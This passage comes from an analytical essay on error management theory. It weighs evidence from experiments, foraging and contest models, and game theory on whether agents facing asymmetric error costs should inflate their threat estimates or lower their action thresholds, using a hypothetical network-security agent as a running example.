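Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the effect of present costs from that of an inherited bias. They recruited 670 people, mostly students, for 20 sessions at the University of Zurich. In each round, a monitor rolled a die where the others could hear it but not see it. The state was "red" if the die showed a 1 or a 2 and "blue" otherwise, so red had a probability of one third. The participants, usually 34 at a time, then guessed the colour one after another. Before guessing, each saw a private signal that matched the true colour 60% of the time.

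In half of the treatments, a correct guess won 3 Swiss francs and a wrong guess lost 3, so either error cost 6 francs. In the other half, the stakes doubled when the state was red. Guessing blue when the state was red cost 12 francs (the difference between winning 6 and losing 6), while guessing red when it was blue still cost 6. Missing red corresponds to missing a threat, but it cost only twice as much as the opposite error.

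With this modest change, participants guessed red 58.8% of the time, compared with 16.9% when the costs were equal. They missed the red state less often and raised many more false alarms in the more common blue state.

A shift in the action threshold alone would produce most of this. By Bayes' rule, a red signal raises the probability of red from 33% to 43%, and a blue signal lowers it to 25%. With equal costs the threshold is 50%, so someone with accurate beliefs who relied on their own signal and wanted to maximise their expected winnings would never guess red. With a cost asymmetry of 2 the threshold falls to 33%, and the same person would guess red after every red signal, or 47% of the time on average. The participants' rate rose by 42 percentage points, close to the predicted 47.

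Participants guessed red more often than the calculation predicts under both cost schemes. Some of this is probably noise. When the costs differed, people who dislike losses had an extra reason to guess red, since a wrong guess of red lost 3 francs and a wrong guess of blue lost 6. Participants may also have overestimated the probability of red. Efferson and colleagues recorded choices and didn't ask for probabilities, so their data can't rule this out, but the data do show that caution can change a lot without such overestimates.

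The experimenters tested for *hyperactive agency detection*, a supposed inherited tendency to see agents where there are none. Participants normally read that their income would rise or fall. In the "agency" treatments, the description of the red state was changed to say that "we" would reward or punish them. The odds and payoffs stayed the same, so any increase in red guesses would have been evidence of a bias. The change in wording had no detectable effect.

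This is weak evidence against the bias. The participants had heard the die and knew that it determined the colour, and a phrase about punishment gave them little reason to suspect a hidden enemy. Efferson and colleagues accept that the wording may not have triggered the bias, or may have triggered it too weakly to detect. They propose a stronger manipulation for future experiments, in which real people take the place of chance and imitate its results. They also note that a 2019 study by Maij and colleagues on agency detection in threatening situations found no positive evidence of the bias either.

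In half of the treatments, participants could see others' earlier guesses. With equal costs this made little difference, because most people guessed blue anyway. With unequal costs, the higher stakes for red exactly offset its lower probability, and the early guesses could sway a whole group. Some groups settled mostly on red and others mostly on blue, while the average rate of red guesses hardly changed. Efferson and colleagues had expected this effect in every treatment, but their model correctly predicted it only where the costs and the odds were balanced. A group can therefore share a habit of false alarms even if all its members reason well.

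### How strong a bias must be to mislead

The same model also covers people who do misread the evidence. Each person receives signals about whether there is a threat and updates by Bayes' rule, but has a wrong idea of how often the signals give a false alarm. Efferson and colleagues ask when such a person's threat estimate will tend to rise even though there is no threat. The answer depends on three quantities:

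- $\hat{p}$ is the person's current threat estimate.
- $\hat{q}$ is how often the person thinks the signals are right, which is somewhere between one half and 1.
- $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. When there is no threat, the person perceives an "all clear" with probability $\hat{q}-\alpha$ instead of $\hat{q}$.

With no threat present, the person perceives a danger signal with probability $1-\hat{q}+\alpha$. The person, however, expects one with probability $\hat{q}\hat{p}+(1-\hat{q})(1-\hat{p})$, which adds up the true and false alarms and simplifies to $1-\hat{q}+\hat{p}(2\hat{q}-1)$. The threat estimate rises on average only if danger signals appear more often than the person expects. Setting the first expression greater than the second gives

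$$\hat{p} < \frac{\alpha}{2\hat{q}-1}$$

Without a bias, $\alpha$ is zero and the condition never holds, so beliefs tend towards the truth. Suppose instead that people think their signals are 60% accurate and $\alpha$ is 0.1, which makes the right-hand side 0.5. On average, someone who starts out almost sure there is no threat will become more worried, and someone who starts out thinking a threat is 80% likely will become less worried. Neither gets close to the truth, but the bias doesn't keep moving them further from it. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 or more, the right-hand side is at least 1, and everyone's estimate tends to rise towards certainty in a threat that doesn't exist.

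If people think their signals are 90% accurate, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 misleads only those whose estimate is below one eighth. Efferson and colleagues call 0.1 the largest possible bias in this case and conclude that its effects are fundamentally limited. But by their own definition, $\alpha$ can be as large as $\hat{q}$, here 0.9, and any value from 0.8 upwards would mislead everyone. The effects are therefore limited only when the bias is mild, even for people who trust their signals.

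The condition also holds for people who learn by watching others, as long as everyone has the same bias and nobody knows about it. Efferson and colleagues simulated sequences of 201 such people with a strong bias, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a $\hat{q}$ of 0.6. Beliefs consistently moved away from the truth only in simulations with a bias. But when people nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payoff, each choice revealed little about the chooser's private signal, and beliefs changed slowly. In several simulations with unequal costs, most people took the defensive action while the threat estimate remained low.

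A mild bias pushes estimates in the wrong direction only when they are already near the truth, so Efferson and colleagues advise experimenters to look for biases in people whose initial beliefs are nearly accurate.

### Stated probabilities that move with the stakes

When psychologists ask people for probabilities or other estimates, the answers often depend on the consequences of being wrong. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviews this evidence and explains it by *asymmetric loss*. If overestimating would be worse than underestimating, or the reverse, people shift their answer away from the worse mistake. Weber suggests that people start from their best guess and then imagine alternatives, and that fear makes them imagine more alternatives on the dangerous side. She regards this as a sensible response to the consequences of misjudging, and points out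 that the effect should disappear when the two mistakes are equally bad and reverse when overestimating is worse.

Weber's clearest example is a 1979 experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner about used cars rather than threats. Participants saw several estimates of a car's value and judged its true value, some as the buyer's agent and some as the seller's. The buyers' agents gave more weight to the lower estimates and the sellers' agents to the higher ones. Weber illustrates their model with a vintage Volvo that a mechanic values at 2,300 dollars and an uncle at 1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might put the value at 2,150 dollars, but might say 2,025 when buying the car and 2,275 when selling it.

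Weber and Hilton reported a similar effect for probabilities in 1990. They asked people what number a phrase such as "slight chance" stood for in a medical forecast. Among people who thought they were equally likely to get skin cancer and stomach trouble, the phrase meant a higher probability for skin cancer. Other researchers have found the opposite pattern with such phrases. In *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), Harris doubts that these studies reveal much about beliefs, because the meaning of vague words depends on context. A doctor may say "possibly" to soften bad news that is nearly certain, and a patient who takes the word to mean a high probability has understood correctly.

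Harris used a task with numerical answers and a correct value. Participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells representing the trees in an orchard, with one colour for trees that bore bad apples. The bad apples were fatally poisonous in one version of the story and merely sour in the other. Everyone estimated the probability that the farmer's young daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. The grids were the same in both versions, and the cells were hard to count. Harris ran seven experiments, all online, with this story or a similar one.

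| Experiment | Comparison | People analysed | Higher estimates? | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisonous or sour apples | 73 | Yes | 9% |
| 2 | The same | 100 | Yes | 4% |
| 3 | The same, with new colours and proportions | 227 | Yes | 2% |
| 4 | Bomb may fall on a city or on empty fields | 61 | No | under 1% |
| 5 | The same, with a grid over the map | 110 | No | under 1% |
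| 6 | Poisonous apples, with or without a way to protect the daughter | 192 | Yes, if she can be protected | 3% |
| 7 | Aircraft debris may fall on a town or on wasteland, with or without a choice of site | 205 | Yes, mainly if there is a choice | 2% |

The last column excludes differences due to the proportion of dangerous cells, which affected the answers far more than the story did. Harris, Corner and Hahn published five of these experiments in *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009). The two that found no effect, Experiments 4 and 5, appear only in the thesis.

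Those two null results led Harris to his explanation. In the bomb story the aircraft is already out of fuel, so no estimate could save the city. In the orchard story the farmer might still keep his daughter away from the trees, and an estimate that was too low could lead to her death. Experiment 6 tested this explanation. Both groups read about poisonous apples, but one read that the farmer had run out of ways to protect his daughter. The other read that he was considering an electric fence, which might itself injure her, and wanted the estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates, except for the grid in which nearly all the trees were poisonous.

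Experiment 7 varied both severity and control, and its evidence is less clear. Estimates were higher for the town than for the wasteland when the air force could still choose another site, but not when it had no alternative. A test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not significant, although a test of the exact pattern Harris had predicted was.

It is hard to say whether any belief changed in these experiments. A participant who thinks that 50% of the trees are poisonous, and who knows that a worried father will use the answer, might say 55% to be on the safe side. That answer would then be a cautious act, produced by an accurate belief and an asymmetric loss. If severity distorted the belief itself, it should have done so in the hopeless cases too, since the picture and the poison were the same. Harris similarly concludes that the stakes don't inherently bias people's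 probability estimates. His four experiments on desirable outcomes found no effect either.

Alternatively, people may form inflated beliefs only when they can do something about the danger. Paying participants for accuracy would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Harris didn't do this.

In an older experiment that did involve money, the effect went the other way. Pruitt and Hoge (1965) had participants watch a series of flashes from two lights and estimate the probability that the next flash would come from one of them, which would win or lose them up to 50 cents. The more they stood to lose from that flash, the *lower* their estimates were. Harris suspects that they didn't expect an experimenter to take their money. If so, their estimates were reasonable inferences from the situation, not wishful thinking.

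### Approaching sounds and sexual interest

Neuhoff's 2001 finding that people judge an approaching sound to be closer to arriving than it is, one of the best-known examples of error management, remains open to dispute. A listener in a laboratory doesn't need to get out of the way, so an early estimate is harder to explain as a precaution than an early dodge would be. The experimenter also knows the true answer. This makes the finding a better candidate for a biased estimate than most of the evidence from everyday caution. But it doesn't show that our ancestors would have done any worse with accurate estimates and an earlier response, and this is where McKay and Efferson disagree with Haselton and Nettle.

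The other example is men's judgements of women's sexual interest, with which the theory began. Perilloux and Kurzban asked in 2015 whether men overestimate this interest at all. Murray and colleagues, including Haselton, concluded from a preregistered study in 2017 that they do. But it is hard to establish how interested the women really were. If researchers take women's own reports as the standard, a gap could mean that the men exaggerate or that the women understate.

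### Doctors who overestimate disease

Doctors often overestimate the probability of conditions that may be fatal if missed. Wallsten (1981), in *Physician and Medical Student Bias in Evaluating Diagnostic Information*, reanalysed judgements of growths that might have been malignant tumours, benign cysts or normal variations, and found that the people making the diagnoses overestimated the probability of a tumour. Harris objects that malignant tumours are also rare, and that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, including harmless ones. He raises the same objection to studies in which weather forecasters overestimated the chance of severe storms.

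More recent evidence has a similar limitation. The Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* describes a survey that asked more than 550 clinicians to estimate the probability of disease from a patient's symptoms and test results, such as the probability of pneumonia in a 35-year-old smoker with a fever and a cough. Their estimates were generally too high. Fear of missing a disease could explain this, but so could ordinary difficulty with probabilities.

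Poses, Cebul and Wigton (1995), in *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, instead looked at whether correcting the belief changes the action. They used data from a trial at university health services in Pennsylvania and Nebraska, where some of the clinicians treating students with sore throats had been trained to judge the probability of a streptococcal infection, the kind that antibiotics can cure. If inflated estimates had been the reason for prescribing antibiotics, better estimates should have led to fewer prescriptions. The paper concludes in its subtitle that improving physicians' knowledge of probabilities "may not affect their decisions".

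On that evidence, the clinicians' caution did not depend on their overestimates. They may have had a low threshold for prescribing all along, or may have lowered it as their estimates came down. They may also have been responding to something other than the risk of infection, such as what their patients expected.

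## When can a distorted belief do better than a shifted threshold?

The inflating network agent and the accurate one both lose 1,350. A distorted belief can at best tie with an accurate one when the agent is free to set its own threshold and the belief affects only its choice of action. It can do better only if the agent can't combine accurate estimates with a low threshold, or if the belief itself changes something else, such as an opponent's behaviour.

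### Limits on brains and on natural selection

McKay and Efferson had asked error management theorists what kept accurate beliefs from evolving. Johnson and colleagues answered that brains often lack good information about how likely and how harmful each error is, and that combining many variables takes effort and introduces further mistakes. They added that a bias might have required less energy, allowed quicker reactions or used existing mental machinery. It was also possible that accurate beliefs with a low threshold would have been the better design but that natural selection was unable to produce them.

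A bias saves effort only if it replaces the work of estimating the odds of hostility. The inflating agent still has to estimate those odds, just as the accurate agent does, and then also has to multiply them. If a bias did replace the estimate, the agent might not need a belief at all. An agent that blocked every party that asked for credentials would also lose 1,350, without estimating a probability.

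Acting quickly doesn't require a distorted belief either. An animal that leaps away before identifying a shape in the grass gains time by acting on less evidence, without overrating it. A network filter with a microsecond to decide could likewise block traffic first and estimate the threat afterwards.

Missing information isn't a good reason to exaggerate a threat either. An agent that doesn't know how common hostile parties are should spread its probability over the possibilities rather than put it all on the most dangerous ones. It may also be unable to learn how bad a miss would be, because the mistakes that would teach it are often fatal. Selection could compensate for that ignorance over many generations, but it could do so as easily through an inherited threshold as through an inherited bias.

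Evolvability is harder to dismiss, because little is known about which traits of ancestral brains selection could modify. Evolution tends to reuse what exists. Blumstein, in *Fourteen Security Lessons from Antipredator Behavior*, gives the example of rodents, which first used alarm calls to show predators that they had been seen and only later to warn one another. If early animals had an adjustable sense of danger but always fled at the same level of it, selection could have made them more cautious only by adjusting that sense. But they might equally well have had an adjustable tendency to flee. Johnson and colleagues cite neuroscience to support the idea that biases are often cognitive, but the studies they cite are about unrealistic optimism, which is the opposite of exaggerated fear.

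The last constraint is what biologists call a *fitness valley*. Natural selection can't easily reach a better design if the intermediate steps are worse than the starting point. In a population of inflating network agents, a mutant with accurate beliefs and the old 50% threshold would never block anyone, and its loss would rise from 1,350 to 1,900. A mutant with the inflated beliefs and a 5% threshold would block everyone and lose 9,900. Only an agent with both mutations would get back to 1,350.

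Smaller mutations could avoid this valley. An agent that multiplied the odds by 10 instead of 19 would still put the parties that ask for credentials just above 50%, so it would block the same ones. Its descendants could then lower the threshold a little without harm. But selection wouldn't favor these changes, because the accurate agent they lead to does no better on this decision. The argument can therefore explain why a bias would persist once it had evolved, but not why it evolved first. A population of accurate agents with low thresholds would have just as much difficulty evolving the bias.

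Few of these limits apply to engineered agents. A designer can change the estimate and the threshold at the same time, so the agent doesn't have to pass through a worse intermediate stage. Blumstein points out that people can create new variation, while evolution is limited to what already exists, although building something new takes resources. Adjusting the threshold usually takes fewer, because a designer can make an existing system more cautious by changing one number.

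The clearest case is a component whose threshold nobody can change. Suppose a purchased firewall blocks any party with a score above 0.5. The only way to make it more cautious is to multiply the odds by 19 before passing them to the firewall. The agent can still keep the original 10% for its own records. A small model may also lack the capacity to estimate every probability well, which can matter when engineers choose between cost-weighted training and moving the threshold.

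### How much should prey fear predators?

Most of the decisions so far have had two options, but a foraging animal also has to decide how much to forage. If it stays in its burrow it will starve, and the longer it spends outside, the more likely a predator is to catch it. The biologists Bouskila and Blumstein modelled this trade-off in 1992 and concluded that an animal with imperfect information should overestimate the risk of predation. According to Johnson and colleagues, they found a "zone of tolerance" in which overestimating the risk reduced an animal's expected fitness only slightly, and by less than predation might reduce it. But Blumstein notes that an animal certain of being killed would never come out to eat.

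Johnson and colleagues also report that the overestimating animals in this model had lower mortality than the others. That is weaker evidence than it may seem, since extra caution nearly always lowers an animal's risk of predation. Selection favours the animals that leave the most descendants, and those may take more risks.

Abrams (1994), in *Should prey overestimate the risk of predation*, found that the best direction of error varies. If underestimating the danger does less harm than overestimating it, animals with imperfect information should behave as though the danger were lower than it is. Equally plausible assumptions about starvation favoured overestimation in some models and underestimation in others. The same journal published a reply in 1995, *Prey under stochastic conditions should probably overestimate predation risk*, so the two sides still disagreed about which direction was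 more common.

A small example shows how the assumptions about starvation can matter. Let $m$ be the danger per unit of foraging and $e$ the animal's foraging effort, so that its loss from predation is $me$. Its loss from starvation falls as it forages more. The true value of $m$ is 4, and the animal chooses the effort that would be best if its estimate of $m$ were correct.

| Loss from starvation | Best effort | Extra loss if the animal's estimate is 1 | Extra loss if the animal's estimate is 7 |
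|---|---|---|---|
| $1/e$ | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| $\tfrac{2}{3}(50-e)^{3/2}$ | 34 | 18 | 54 |

With a starvation loss of $1/e$, an animal that underestimates the danger by 3 doubles its effort, while one that overestimates it by 3 cuts its effort by only a quarter, so overestimating is much less harmful. With the other formula, overestimating does three times as much harm as underestimating. The difference comes from the third derivative of the starvation curve, which describes how its curvature changes. Abrams found that, when uncertainty is not too large, a negative third derivative (as with $1/e$) usually favours overestimation and a positive one usually favours underestimation.

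Whether an animal gains from a distorted estimate also depends on how it uses its evidence. Suppose starvation follows $1/e$ and the animal acts directly on its impression of the danger, which is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. When the true danger is 4, its average loss is 4.58. Adding 1 to every impression would lower the average to 4.24, so this animal benefits from exaggerating the danger.

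Now suppose that the animal weighs its evidence properly and gives equal probability to a danger of 1 and a danger of 7. Its expected loss from predation at effort $e$ is the average of $e$ and $7e$, which is $4e$, the same as if it knew the danger to be 4. The best effort is therefore the one for a danger of 4, whichever formula describes starvation, and exaggerating the danger would only make the animal worse off.

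*Safety Cues Can Give Prey More Valuable Information Than Danger Cues* (Luttbeg, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020) models prey of this kind. The simulated prey assign a probability to every level of risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule when they notice a cue. They work out the best effort for each level and average these efforts, weighted by the probabilities, without ever settling on a single estimate of the risk. This average only approximates the best overall effort. In the example with dangers of 1 and 7 and a starvation loss of $1/e$, it gives an effort of 0.69, which is bolder than the best effort of 0.5.

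Luttbeg and colleagues found that these prey did better by attending to cues that are precise about low risks, such as other animals singing or feeding in the open, than to cues that are precise about high risks. A more precise estimate greatly affects what the prey do when risk is low, but hardly affects it when risk is high, because they then forage little whatever the exact level.

### Choosing a single number

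Sometimes an agent must commit to one number. Suppose the network agent must say how many hostile parties will arrive tomorrow, so that its operator can reserve enough capacity to investigate them. The agent considers every number from 40 to 120 equally likely. Each hostile party above the stated number adds 3 to the loss, because nobody will be free to investigate it, and each unit of unused capacity adds 1.

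Raising the stated number by one saves 3 if the true count is higher and wastes 1 if it isn't. The agent should therefore keep raising it until the true count is three times as likely to be below the number as above it. That point is the 75th percentile of the distribution, which here is 100. In general, the best number is the quantile

$$\frac{C_{\text{under}}}{C_{\text{under}} + C_{\text{over}}}$$

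where the two costs are those of being one unit too low and one unit too high. Reporting 100 has an expected cost of 30, compared with 40 for reporting the midpoint of 80.

The agent's distribution is undistorted, and it chooses the number 100 by taking the costs into account, much as it would choose an action threshold. An observer who saw only that number might think that the agent overestimates hostility. Weber explains why stated probabilities move with the stakes by treating them as choices of this kind.

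The percentile rule applies to quantities like a count, not to the probability that a particular party is hostile. If the agent thinks that probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the probability to use for a single decision is 10%. Reporting a higher figure to be safe would count the harm of a miss twice, because the 5% threshold already accounts for that harm.

A biologist who infers an animal's estimate of danger from its foraging will find overestimation whenever the animal acts on a value from the upper end of a calibrated distribution. This resolves much of the dispute over whether prey overestimate danger. The biologist may also be testing the animal in surroundings unlike those it evolved in. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) argues that rules suited to a varied world, where conditions tend to persist for a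 while, can look irrational in a simple experiment. For example, an animal that stays hidden long after a predator has left the laboratory may be acting on the sound assumption that predators usually linger.

Researchers still disagree about whether real animals can represent anything like a distribution. If an animal has only a single noisy impression to act on, a built-in upward or downward correction may help it, depending on which error does more harm. Abrams adds that greater accuracy was beneficial in almost all of his models when it was easy enough to obtain. Many species do make some effort to assess threats accurately. Blumstein describes prey that approach a predator to see whether it is hunting, since fleeing from a lion that has just eaten wastes energy.

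### Overconfidence in a contest

A bias might also help an agent deal with opponents. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, model two individuals who each decide whether to claim a resource worth $r$. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses $c$, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each misjudges the other's strength by $\varepsilon$, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, and adds a bias $k$ to its estimate of its own strength. It claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger. Overestimating oneself has the same effect here as underestimating the opponent, so overconfidence makes an individual less cautious.

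When the resource is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of fighting, the only stable population is one in which everyone is overconfident by exactly $\varepsilon$. When it is worth less than a third of the cost, a population of underconfident individuals is stable. Between these values, a mixture of the two is always stable, while an unbiased population is stable only if the misjudgements are small. In simulations where the size of the misjudgement varied continuously, overconfidence took over once the resource was worth about 0.7 times the cost, and unbiased individuals persisted at only one exact ratio.

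In the model, overconfident individuals do well because they don't walk away from contests they would have won, and because stronger rivals sometimes hesitate to claim. Their confidence doesn't scare those rivals off, since nobody can observe anyone else's confidence.

An individual with accurate beliefs could take advantage of the same facts. Suppose everyone else is overconfident by $\varepsilon$, and this individual sees itself as slightly the weaker, by less than $\varepsilon$. Since its impression is always wrong by $\varepsilon$ in one direction or the other, it is about equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker. If it is the stronger, it will get the resource and will have to fight for it half the time. If it is the weaker, its opponent will always claim, and it will fight and lose. Claiming is therefore worth

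$$\frac{1}{2}\left(r-\frac{c}{2}\right)+\frac{1}{2}(-c)=\frac{r}{2}-\frac{3c}{4}$$

which is positive when $r$ is more than 1.5 times $c$, the same point at which overconfidence takes over. Johnson and Fowler make this calculation in their supplement, although they print $r/4$ where their own definitions give $r/2$.

A shifted threshold is as simple a shortcut as overconfidence. Claiming when one's perceived advantage plus $\varepsilon$ is above zero is the same rule as claiming when the perceived advantage is above $-\varepsilon$. Johnson and Fowler argue that overconfidence is useful because it leads to the same claims without the calculation, but a shifted threshold does this too. The unbiased individuals in their model do badly because Johnson and Fowler let them claim only when they think they are stronger, and never with a lower threshold.

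### Beliefs that opponents can see

A belief can influence an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. Heller and Winter (2020) analyse such games in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, and require that agents be committed to acting on their biased beliefs and that opponents respond to the resulting behaviour. In one of their examples, two firms with no production costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both have accurate beliefs, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9.

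Suppose one firm is convinced the other will produce nothing, so it produces 1/2, as a monopolist would. The other firm knows this, and its best response is to produce 1/4. The price is then 1/4, so the deluded firm earns 1/8, more than it earned with accurate beliefs, and its rival earns 1/16.

The firm could also have earned 1/8 without any false belief, by publicly committing to produce 1/2. Economists call this a *Stackelberg strategy*, the best strategy for a player who can commit before the other responds. Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium of roughly this kind, in which one player has a fixed belief and always plays such a strategy while the other has accurate beliefs.

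A false belief is useful here because it makes the commitment credible. A firm with accurate beliefs that merely announced a quantity of 1/2 would be tempted to break its word. Once its rival had settled on 1/4, the firm could cut production to 3/8 and earn 9/64 instead of 8/64. The rival could foresee this and ignore the announcement. The deluded firm isn't tempted, because it thinks 1/2 is the best quantity. This is an advantage for people, who find it hard to bind themselves.

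Software is easier to commit to a policy in advance. Heller and Winter show that their model also describes an unbiased player who chooses a biased agent to play on its behalf, which is close to what a developer does when deploying an AI agent. But a developer who can choose the agent's beliefs can usually choose its policy too. A network operator that wants to deter attackers could publish a rule to block any party with at least a 2% chance of being hostile, and let outsiders inspect the code. Attackers care about whether the agent will block them, whatever it believes about them. A distorted belief would deter them better only if they could verify it more easily than the rule, or if the operator could secretly drop the rule but not the belief.

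The strategic argument also gives little support to exaggerated threat beliefs in particular. In most of the games Heller and Winter study, the biases that survive are wishful, with each player thinking the opponent is behaving more favourably than it is, like the firm that expected no competition. Pessimism survives in a less common class of games, in which one player does best to invest more when the other invests more, while the other does best to invest less when the first invests more.

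Biased beliefs also leave the possible outcomes unchanged when either player has a *dominant action*, one that is best whatever the other player does. For example, an attacker who loses nothing by trying will try no matter how fearful the agent is. Opponents who learn about a bias may also compensate for it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that women may respond to overconfident men by becoming more reserved, and that men would then need even more overconfidence, leading to an arms race.

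### The "better safe than sorry" argument

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking whether natural selection favours true beliefs. Stich, whose cautious omnivore McKay and Dennett discussed, argued that natural selection often favours assuming danger on slight evidence, even though most of the resulting beliefs are false. Christopher Stephens named this the "better safe than sorry" argument in *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* (2001). When true beliefs are an advantage depends partly on what it means for beliefs to be reliable.

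In *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, Nanay (2023) illustrates the argument with two mice. The first has a "cat indicator" that goes off when anything approaches, even the shadow of a plane, and the mouse runs away every time. The second mouse's indicator responds only to things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers. The second mouse is right more often, but the first is more likely to survive where there are many cats without whiskers.

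Nanay draws on a distinction by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A system has high *Cartesian reliability* if most of its beliefs are true, and high *Jamesian reliability* if it believes most of the truths that matter. Suppose the network agent recorded a firm belief that each party it blocked was hostile. Its Cartesian reliability would be 10%, because 55 of its 550 beliefs would be true. Its Jamesian reliability would be 55%, because it would have identified 55 of the 100 hostile parties. If it believed that every party was hostile, its Cartesian reliability would fall to 1% and its Jamesian reliability would rise to 100%. The best balance depends on the environment, so Nanay concludes that selection doesn't favour either kind of reliability in every environment.

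An agent has to make this trade-off in its beliefs only if they are all-or-nothing. If it has graded estimates, it can lower its threshold instead. In *Mice Managing Mistakes*, a mouse must jump across a gap to reach some cheese. She may refuse a jump she would probably complete because a fall would hurt her so badly, and she doesn't have to believe that she would fall.

It is also unclear whether the jumpy mouse has false beliefs. Its indicator is usually wrong if it means "a cat is coming", but nearly always right if it means "something is coming that could be a cat". Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, ask how to choose between hypotheses like these, when one attributes occasional false beliefs to an animal and the other attributes only true ones. The mouse's survival can't settle the question, because both readings predict that it runs on the same occasions.

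Nanay argues that selection does favour accuracy in the representations that directly guide an action. An animal that eats apples must represent an apple's position, size and weight correctly to pick it up. The jumpy mouse may gain from running too often, but not from being wrong about where its hole is. An agent that overestimates hostility may still block the right parties, but only if it is right about which connection belongs to which party. So a distorted belief can be harmless only if the distortion is confined to whether to act.

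The table below lists the conditions and the design that each one favours.

| Condition | Design it favours |
|---|---|
| The agent makes one decision and can adjust both its estimate and its threshold | Neither: the two designs tie |
| There is too little time or computing power to estimate probabilities | A simple rule for acting, with no probability attached |
| Another component acts at 50% and nobody can change it | An inflated score for that component, with the accurate estimate kept separately |
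| Selection can make only large changes, to one trait at a time | Whichever design evolved first |
| The response is graded and the agent can represent a range of possibilities | An honest distribution, with the response chosen to suit the costs |
| The response is graded and the agent acts on a single noisy impression | A biased estimate, high or low depending on which error does more harm |
| Opponents can't observe the belief | A shifted threshold, which does as well as a bias |
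| Opponents respond to what they observe, and the agent can bind itself publicly | Accurate beliefs and a public commitment |
| Opponents respond to what they observe, and the agent can't bind itself | A biased belief, though usually one that *underestimates* the opponent |
| The belief guides how the agent carries out the action | An accurate belief |

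## What happens when a distorted estimate is reused or passed on?

The inflating network agent matches the accurate one because its multiplier of 19 equals the cost asymmetry of one decision. But an estimate is usually used more than once. The agent may need it again after the costs change, an engineer may read it in a log, or another agent may treat it as evidence.

### After the costs change

Suppose the operator starts backing up its machines every hour, which reduces the loss from letting a hostile party through from 19 to 4. The loss from a false alarm is still 1, so the correct threshold for blocking rises from 5% to 20%. The accurate agent estimates a 10% chance that a party asking for credentials is hostile, so it now lets the party through. The inflating agent still estimates 68%, above its 50% cut-off, and blocks the party. Over the 10,000 parties, the accurate agent blocks nobody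 and loses 400, from 100 misses at 4 each. The inflating agent loses 675, with 495 from false alarms and 180 from 45 misses.

Giving the inflating agent the new threshold of 20% wouldn't help, since its estimate of 68% would still be too high. The agent needs a smaller multiplier. Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives 4 to 9, or 31%, which is below its existing cut-off. The agent therefore has to revise its opinion of the party because the operator bought a backup system, although it has learned nothing new about the party.

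The loss from a miss can also rise. If it rose to 300, the agent should block even the parties that don't ask for credentials, about 0.5% of which are hostile. The accurate agent would block everyone and lose 9,900. The inflating agent would put the chance that such a party is hostile at about 8%, which is still too low for it to block them, so it would keep letting them through and lose 13,995. An agent that exaggerates threats can thus be less cautious than it should be if its exaggeration suits earlier, smaller losses.

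### Caution counted twice

An agent that multiplies the odds by 19 and also uses the 0.05 threshold will act once the true probability reaches about 0.28%. This would be sensible only if a miss were 361 times as bad as a false alarm.

This can happen without anyone being careless. One engineer builds the multiplier into the agent. Two years later a colleague sees "probability of hostility: 8%" in the log, looks up the costs, works out the correct threshold of 5% and sets the agent to block. The agent now blocks all 10,000 parties. The mistake may go unnoticed for a long time, because an agent that blocks everyone never lets an attacker through.

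### Estimates that travel

Suppose three agents handle a case in turn. A scanner examines a party and passes its estimate to a gatekeeper, which passes its own estimate to a supervisor. Only the scanner has any evidence, so the other two should leave its estimate unchanged. But all three multiply the odds by 19 as a precaution.

| Stage | Odds of hostility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
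| After the scanner | 19 to 999 | 1.9% |
| After the gatekeeper | 361 to 999 | 27% |
| After the supervisor | 6,859 to 999 | 87% |

A chance of one in a thousand has become 87%. If the supervisor blocks above 50%, the chain behaves as though a miss were 6,859 times as bad as a false alarm. Smaller exaggerations also accumulate. Ten agents that each double the odds would turn one in a thousand into 51%.

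A single agent can do the same thing to itself if it inflates its estimate after every observation and starts from the inflated figure next time. Contact without a request for credentials is reassuring because 95% of harmless parties behave this way and only 45% of hostile ones do, so the odds of hostility should fall to 9/19 of what they were. If the agent then multiplies the odds by 19, they end up nine times as high as before the contact. After three such contacts, each independent of the others, an accurate agent's estimate falls from 1% to about 0.1%, while the self-inflating agent's rises from 1% to 88%, although the party has done nothing suspicious.

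A much smaller multiplier is enough to mislead the agent if it is applied at every contact. An average contact with a harmless party should lower the odds that the party is hostile by a factor of about 1.8. If the agent also multiplies those odds by more than 1.8 each time, it will eventually become certain that every harmless party is hostile.

### One belief for many goals

These failures all occur because a threshold applies to one decision, while an estimate describes the world and may be useful for any number of decisions. The table below lists five actions the network agent might take toward a party with a 10% chance of being hostile. The last column gives the estimate the agent would need if it always used a 50% threshold and relied on inflating the estimate to choose correctly.

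| Action | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Correct threshold | Correct choice | Estimate needed with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a copy of its messages | 99 | 0.01 | Act | 92% |
| Block it from a sensitive machine | 19 | 0.05 | Act | 68% |
| Slow down its connection | 4 | 0.20 | Don't act | 31% |
| End a contract with it | 1 | 0.50 | Don't act | 10% |
| Accuse it in public | 1/4 | 0.80 | Don't act | 3% |

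An agent that put all its caution into its estimates would need five different estimates for the same party, and it would have to derive them all from the accurate 10%. Keeping the 10% and using five thresholds is simpler. An agent with one goal gains nothing from doing this, but the case for it grows stronger with each added goal, particularly if the designer can't foresee them all.

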